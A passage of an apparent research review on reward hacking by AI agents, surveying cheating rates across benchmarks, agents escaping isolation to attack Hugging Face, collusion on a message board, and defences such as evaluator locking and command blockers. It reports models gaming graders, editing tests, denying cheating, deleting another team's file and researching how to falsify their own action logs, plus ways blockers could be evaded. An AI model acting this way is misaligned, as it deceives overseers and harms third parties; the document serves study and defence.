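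| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose on the hard tasks for all 13 models. A typical honest solution took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes long compared with the available shortcut. When the tasks formed a chain, cheating rose sharply at the fifth task, the first whose result the model couldn't check itself, because the grader used hidden data.

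DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero are useful to compare because they share the same design and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated much more often, which suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but the models' later training also differed in other ways.

These rates may be too low. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules hadn't flagged found no missed exploits, but a sample of 50 can't rule out missed exploits in as many as 6% of such runs, which is more than the measured rate for most models. The rates also depend on the environment, since the average fell from 6.5% to 0.8% when Thaman secured the files and the grader.

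### When cheating decides a capability score

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

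METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
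| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

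METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In its two published examples, the model uncovered information about hidden tests and extracted source code that described the expected answer. Both are gaming rather than tampering, because the model got information it wasn't meant to have but didn't change how METR scored the work. The definition would also cover tampering, so the cheating rate doesn't show how much of each occurred.

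### Telling models not to cheat

A simple remedy is to forbid cheating in the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. One prompt didn't mention cheating, another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

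The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the strictest prompt. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation system. Four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so a few runs could account for these increases.

Instructions therefore help, though less reliably than stricter wording did for GPT-5 on the self-contained problems in ImpossibleBench. Rogero notes that models sometimes break a rule against cheating even while mentioning it in their reasoning. Misunderstanding is a much less plausible explanation for these cases than for the chess games with an ambiguous prompt.

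Models may also be dishonest about cheating afterwards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most denied it when asked.

### What counts as cheating

A single experiment can produce several cheating rates. Without any instruction, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore produced 37.1% of the passes, or about 15% of all tasks. The 33.0% figure is how often models cheated, which is higher than 15% because a model can cheat and still fail.

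An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found far less cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. It identified four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which Kouremetis puts at 0.3% of the logs. But the audit covered older models and counted only tasks that a model solved by finding a flag or walkthrough online. Kouremetis also counted models that read answers from the evaluation system itself, so the two figures don't show that cheating became a hundred times as common.

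*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems where an agent could either write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files: extra hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. Only the file check separates tampering from gaming, but it can't detect code that merely lists the answers. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

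Cheating is harder to measure in unclear cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspectors and language model judges can both be unreliable. It therefore plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This gives reliable counts for the planted exploits, but a model might avoid those and use one that nobody planned.

### The Hugging Face incident

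Cheating on a benchmark normally affects only an isolated computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped that isolation during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was an unreleased research model running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

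The agents were supposed to work separately but found a message board they could use to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. That is more than half, but it isn't the model's overall cheating rate, because the 1,200 exclude agents that never found the board.

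OpenAI identifies attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on a task.

METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The two accounts are compatible. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so these agents' further efforts could not improve their scores.

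The incident involved both gaming and attempted tampering. Getting an answer without doing the task is gaming. The agents also worked together on general ways to fool or alter the scorer, and researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. Falsifying those records would be input tampering. Because this was an evaluation, the scores were not being used to train the agents. However, OpenAI found that similar attempts to search for hidden files and test the limits of the system had become more common during an earlier training run, and that training had reinforced them.

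One agent's messages could also change what another agent did. Vaid (2026) studied this effect in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had seen no work by teammates, 33% cheated. Among those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

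Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that was merely labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none). Testing an agent alone can therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a group.

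### The latest public rates

The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each variant ran five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

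| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A rate of about 4% could come from cheating every time in one of the 25 scenarios or from cheating occasionally in many of them. A user whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating much more often in the first case.

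Faisal describes a broad definition of cheating that includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is gaming if the score measures only free space, because the agent achieved the stated goal at the expense of something the user would take for granted. It isn't tampering, because the space really was free. The overall rate combines such cases with attacks on the scorer, so even 62.8% is not a rate of reward tampering.

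Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may cheat less when it recognizes a test of its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

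The 34% figure could be too low if a model also behaves better when it merely suspects a test. For example, if Fable 5.2 suspected a test in half of the ordinary runs and cheated in 7% of those, it would have to cheat in 61% of the others to average 34%. The half is a made-up number, and nobody has shown that suspecting a test has the same effect as being told about it.

The sentence might also work because its mention of behaviour indicates that the evaluator cares about how the model does the task and not only about the score. In that case, the drop would resemble the effect of the clearer chess prompts. peralice's result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

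How honest two models look relative to each other can depend on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark, but across all of peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers used in its own code. These runs looked at first like mistakes by the grader, so a quick check would have missed the cheating.

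In Anthropic's tests of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers used tools that read the model's internal activity. They found that in 43% of the conversations, the model made a choice shaped by treating the situation as a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, readers can't correct a measured cheating rate for test awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

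Evidence from ordinary use largely avoids this problem but has others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and a report can have several labels. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many other sessions went well, so the reports show that users encounter reward hacking and test tampering but not how often.

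### Whether more capable models cheat more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for detected cheating in METR's tests, and in Thaman's benchmark, o3 was the most successful of the five OpenAI models and also cheated the most. But Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks in that benchmark and never cheated on the standard ones. Across all 13 models in the benchmark, the correlation between success and cheating is only about 0.26. In Gray Swan's results, Claude Opus 5.5 has a much lower rate than its predecessor, Opus 5.

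This is partly because capability has two opposite effects on cheating. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system and used it to copy the original. But a more capable model can also do more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat.

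Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it can do honestly and 20% of the tasks it can't. If it can do 60% of a benchmark honestly, its cheating rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%. If a better model with the same tendencies can do 95% honestly, its rate is about 2%. On a harder benchmark where the better model can do only 60% of the tasks honestly, its rate is 8.6% again. The measured rate would therefore fall on a fixed benchmark but stay the same on one that became harder as models improved. Thaman's results on the hard tasks fit this pattern, although they don't show whether each model could have done a given task honestly.

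Training also affects how much a model cheats, as the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero suggests. Developers can accidentally reward cheating or train against it, so a newer model may cheat more or less than an older one for reasons unrelated to its capability.

The studies measure only the cheating they detect, and a more capable model may hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

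## Whether trained models pursue reward

Causal influence diagrams show what a reward-maximizing agent could gain by tampering, but not whether training produces such an agent. Training uses reward to adjust a policy, but the resulting policy may pursue the reward, the task, or something else that correlated with both during training.

### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans for reward would probably try to take control of it. In their main example, the designer has a perfect measure of the task, a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display, and a computer gives the agent that reading as its reward.

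The agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

During ordinary training, the number on the box and the number the camera sees are always the same, so more data of the same kind can't favour either hypothesis. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent will receive 1, because the computer passes on whatever the camera sees. After that, an agent that plans for reward has no reason to care what the box shows. Putting the paper in front of the camera is input tampering, and it happens even though the box measures the task perfectly.

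The same ambiguity arises when a person sends the rewards. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied the person, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this conclusion.

Their argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of both of these.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on them.
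3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the designer prefers.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this fails for simple systems with restricted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
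6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game it is possible to win. Here the opponents are people who want to keep control of the reward.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the second and fourth assumptions. Suppose 1,000 steps remain, honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and the test takes 10 steps in which the agent earns nothing. Working throughout earns 600. An agent that tests first has 990 steps left, which earn 990 (1 per step) if the camera hypothesis is true and 594 (0.6 per step) if it is false. The test therefore raises the agent's expected reward if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%.

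Once the camera shows a 1 at every step, the agent can gain only by making this arrangement more secure, and extra resources can nearly always help slightly. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

The third assumption is hard to judge for language models. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, which could bias them towards the goals that people usually intend. But the same writing includes many descriptions of AI systems that pursue reward, which could have the opposite effect. The argument also requires an agent that chooses whichever plan it predicts will earn the most reward, which is the part critics dispute most.

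### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents whose main goal is reward. In a policy-gradient algorithm, reward is a number that the training process uses, after the agent has acted, to strengthen or weaken the computations that led to the action. Those computations need not involve any thought of reward.

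In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the system used to recognize the rubbish and carry it to the bin. The system may later learn that it could press the button itself, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. If it can foresee the effects, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A current-RF agent that plans around changes protects its reward function for the same reason.

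Turner rejects two common arguments that trained agents pursue reward. The first relies on theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the most reward, but these assume that the agent tries every action often enough. A real agent doesn't have to try tampering, just as a person doesn't have to try every drug. The second argument is that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. But training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours a desire to reach red objects just as much as a desire for reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

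Some trained agents pursue such a substitute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

### Replies and predictions

Critics reply that Turner's argument covers only some kinds of agent. He limits it to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan, and he accepts that an agent designed to search for the plan with the most reward would seize control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues write about agents that plan, so both arguments can be right. The disagreement is largely about which kind of agent advanced systems will resemble. Some critics think that any highly capable system will plan, and that it will plan to get reward.

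A second reply is that language models have read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts. Turner's original argument assumed that an agent would learn other goals before it had any idea of reward. If a model thinks about what its grader will check and then scores well, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that, when it has to choose, reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

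The two views differ on what a capable agent would do if it had never tampered and then discovered an easy way to do so. Cohen and colleagues would expect it to run the test and take control if the test succeeds. Turner would expect it to carry on with its task, and perhaps to avoid tampering. Both would expect more tampering from an agent whose training had already rewarded tampering.

They also agree that a weak agent will usually not seize its reward, so the lack of such behaviour in weak agents doesn't favour either view. Turner cites Anthropic's 2024 experiment, in which a model very rarely edited its own reward function, as evidence for his prediction. The result is only modest support, because Cohen and colleagues make no prediction about a model that limited, and some of the cheating it had learned did carry over to the reward function.

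### Teaching a model what its grader likes

A model's stated reasoning can't settle whether it pursues reward. Turner notes that when a model writes "to get higher reward", it may loosely mean doing well. A model may also think about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

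Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader and another party want opposite things. For example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code, while users prefer double ones.
2. A language model turns each party's side of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. These describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, so the trained model has no behaviour to imitate.
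3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each does what the grader supposedly likes.

The documents need to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the others probably shared it, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please any of them. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model that read it in a prompt might recognize that it was being tested.

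If P₁ is the rate of some behaviour when the documents say that the grader wants it, and P₂ is the rate when they say that the other party wants it, the measure is

gap = log(P₁/(1 − P₁)) − log(P₂/(1 − P₂)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a behaviour is already very rare or very common.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three coding-style choices and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding task sets, the later versions sided more with the grader against all three. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python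 problems, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main task sets.

In another experiment, which tested honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

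| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped after training on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, even though those documents also said that the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

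Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one matter of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose after that training from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the documents was about editing tests, so the training seems to have taught these models something broader than how to edit them.

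### How far the o3 results go

The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such increase. The effect may depend on how a developer trains a model. The method may also not have worked properly on Olmo, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

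The researchers checked the method on three models, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On all four sets of tasks, the method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. But on three of the sets, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favor the grader. Training on the documents may also change a model in ways unrelated to its beliefs.

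Even taken at face value, the results do not contradict Turner's prediction. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise was the way to finish the task, so the model did not choose reward over the task, and it did not tamper with the grader. The results do show that a model's beliefs about its grader can determine whether it behaves honestly. They fit Turner's account of how reward works if training strengthened a habit of thinking about graders.

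### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

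A simplified calculation shows why. In the earlier example of policy-gradient training, each attempt changed the log-odds of an action by p(1 − p) times its advantage in reward, where p is the probability of the action. Suppose the same formula applies to a strategy. When p is small, p itself then grows by about p² times the advantage and the learning rate. The number of attempts that a rare strategy needs to become common is therefore roughly

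1 / (p × advantage × learning rate).

A strategy that is one-tenth as common at the start of training takes ten times as long to learn. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such patterns "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each task has its own trick, which the model tries 1% of the time, and that the model tries reward-seeking (working out what the grader will reward) only 0.01% of the time. Both earn the same reward, and the advantage times the learning rate is 0.1. A trick then needs about 1,000 attempts at its own task to become common, while reward-seeking needs about 100,000 attempts, which can be spread across all the tasks.

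With 150,000 attempts spread over 10 tasks, each task gets 15,000, so the tricks take over early and leave reward-seeking with no advantage. With 1,000 tasks, each gets only 150 attempts, so the tricks hardly spread and reward-seeking becomes common after about 100,000 attempts. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety also let reward-seeking dominate, even if it was very rare at the start.

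But the same argument applies to any general skill. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the user intended is another general strategy, and it earns as much reward as reward-seeking does unless the grader rewards something else. The outcome also depends on which strategies a model starts with. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as one of two factors, the other being how much a strategy contributes to its own selection. The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because they compare amounts of training, not mixtures of tasks.

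### A high score now or control over time

A model can pursue reward in two different ways. It may seek a high score on its present task, for example by writing code in the style the grader prefers. The evidence from Højmark and colleagues is mainly of this behaviour. Or it may seek control of the reward process over time, for example by behaving well until it gains access to the grader and then making sure nobody can take that access away. Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of agent.

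A model that pursues only its current score can still do serious harm. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. But such a model has no reason to accept a lower score now in order to gain control later.

The definition used by Højmark and colleagues also covers a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Such a model would behave well only while the grader could still affect what it cared about.

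Several remedies for tampering work differently in the two cases:

| Remedy | Model that pursues its present score | Model that pursues lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate grader | Makes good work the best way to score | Leaves a reason to take over the grader |
| Tests that offer a chance to cheat | Can reveal cheating that appears to pay | May reveal nothing, because cheating early risks later access |
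| Further training against bad behaviour | May teach it only what the grader checks | May teach it to wait |
| A short planning horizon | Still allows quick exploits | Removes the benefit of later control |

Cohen and colleagues discuss the short horizon as one remedy, which they call *myopia*. In the camera example, an agent with only 20 steps left would earn 12 by working and at most 10 by testing, so it would keep working. However, this protects against tampering only if the trained model has no aims beyond those steps. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps, which removes one source of longer schemes, but a model could still have long-term aims from other parts of its training.

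The proofs for current-RF optimization and direct learning are similarly limited, because they cover only agents that maximize the stated objective. If Turner is right about policy-gradient training, a policy trained on that objective may pursue something else, and the proofs support few conclusions about such a policy.

Decoupled approval depends less on what the model pursues, because under its assumptions training doesn't favour deliberate or accidental tampering. Keeping the grader out of the model's reach is also useful whatever the model pursues. Turner himself recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent early in training, since an agent that presses it by chance could learn to keep pressing it before understanding what it does.

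## Protecting the grader and limiting what cheating teaches

Developers usually can't tell whether a model pursues its task, its score or something else. In practice they keep the grader out of the model's reach, close the shortcuts they know about, tell the model not to cheat and monitor what it does. They can also try to limit what a model learns when it cheats anyway.

### Scoring with clean copies

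An agent that builds a machine learning model often works in the same folder as the script that scores the model. The agent can raise the score by improving the model or by editing the script. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two defences on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

Under the first defence, *evaluator locking*, the score is calculated with a clean copy of the script that is stored outside the folder. The agent can still edit its own copy, but this doesn't affect the score. The second defence stops the training program from reading the test data, so the model can't learn the answers from it. Editing the script is reward function tampering, while training on the test data is specification gaming.

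Atinafu and Cohen first ran a program that always tried both attacks. In 240 runs under each condition, every attack either always worked or never did:

| Defence | Editing the script works | Training on test data works |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator locking | No | Yes |
| Blocked test data | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

In the next experiment, language model agents were asked only to improve the score. They tried to change the scoring in half of the runs but never read the test data during training. Locking cut successful tampering from 50% to zero, but it also made the typical run 25% to 31% longer, partly because the agents kept repeating the evaluation. When an agent changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2% to the running time.

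The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The two language models were small and old, and both had a rate of exactly half. The runs were split equally between two agent designs, so the same figure would arise if one design always edited the script and the other never did. The agents' limited ability also makes the study a poor test of the lock, and the study did not consider attempts to break out through the operating system. Even a locked script has to open a model file that the agent produced, and that file could contain an attack.

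### Benchmarks that trusted the agent's files

Popular benchmarks have often lacked this kind of separation. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten of them with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

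One common benchmark design runs the tests in the environment where the agent worked and accepts whatever results come out. Restoring the original test files isn't enough, because other files the agent added can change the results. Some benchmarks also left the reference answers where an agent could read them.

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent patch the flaws, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that stayed secure already kept the agent well isolated from the grader. After three rounds of patching, less than 10% of the tasks on four benchmarks were hackable, and on two of these BenchJack could no longer hack any. Patches could not fix the underlying design of benchmarks where the agent and the grader shared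 an environment.

A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the patcher both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. The audit also measures what a determined attacker could do, which may be much more than an ordinary agent would try.

### Closing loopholes during training

A loophole matters more in training than in a benchmark because the reward makes the model exploit it more often. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a coding model trained on real software projects. Programmers had already solved each task, so the solution existed online and in later versions of the project. The model's developers removed the later versions and the links to the online copy.

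Later in training, the agent found ways around this, such as reconnecting the project to the code-hosting site GitHub or downloading it again. The developers couldn't turn off internet access, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, they added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access. The agent is told which action is prohibited.

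The report compares training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent increasingly retrieved existing solutions as it became more capable, so its benchmark score partly measured its skill at finding them. The developers manually inspected runs from training with the blocker and concluded that they had effectively eliminated the cheating. The average run also grew from 50 to 130 steps, which they interpret as a new ability to work on long tasks.

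This is good evidence that the blocker stopped the tricks the developers knew about. But the rule matches only certain text, so a script that assembled the link from pieces might get past it. Someone inspecting by hand could also miss an unfamiliar trick.

A model may keep looking for loopholes after they have been closed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects. The models had no internet access and could only read files, and the project history contained nothing from after the task's starting point. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, but the isolation held throughout. Models typically tried to solve the problem first. When that stalled, they looked for later versions in the project's history, then in the raw storage beneath it, and finally across the rest of the computer.

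Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The Qwen developers' experience fits this explanation, although Gui did not train a model to test it. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. For example, Gui puts listing installed packages in the most serious category, yet one task was to fix a package's dependency on another.

### Whether isolation can keep up

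Everitt and colleagues expect capable enough agents to get around most such defences. The evidence so far is mixed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and believes proper isolation would have prevented all four. They are therefore evidence that people make mistakes when setting up isolation, not that a model defeated working isolation. The OpenAI agent that used a previously unknown flaw in its testing system is better evidence for the view of Everitt and colleagues.

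Isolation held in Gui's experiment and in Atinafu and Cohen's, but Gui's agents could not change any files, and Atinafu and Cohen's were weak. Together with the BenchJack audit, these results suggest that isolation works much better when engineers build it in from the start than when they add it later. They don't show that it will hold against much more capable agents.

Protecting the grader may become harder, because an agent needs to find only one mistake in the defences and every grader has to read or run something the agent produced. But engineers can use capable models to find mistakes first, as BenchJack does.

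### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions are easy to write and don't require an engineer to find every loophole. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested how much the instructions need to reveal. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, each of 89 programming tasks has an added folder called "admin" that contains the task's solution and tests. A program records any access to these files.

Each agent tried every task once under each of five conditions. One condition had no extra instruction. The other four each added a different one: avoid any vulnerability that would let you solve the task in an unintended way, avoid a possible information leak, do not open files with solutions or tests, or do not read the admin folder. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent used the planted files.

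| Model | No instruction | Avoid vulnerabilities | Avoid a leak | No solutions or tests | No admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate of the behaviour, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated it. The three researchers consider the general warning the most realistic condition because developers don't usually know the specific vulnerabilities. Its rates of 12% to 25% are therefore more relevant than the zeros under more specific warnings. They are also minimums, because they count only the planted exploits.

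Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was higher with the general warning than without it, but with one run per task the difference could be due to chance. One run shows how a vague warning can fail. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether using the solution file would be an unintended exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving. Even the most specific instruction left a gap. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it reasoned that running the files there might still be allowed.

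The first column probably overstates cheating. The folder's README describes the solutions and tests but doesn't forbid opening them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. As with Hoang's chess games, using an available file is different from breaking a stated rule.

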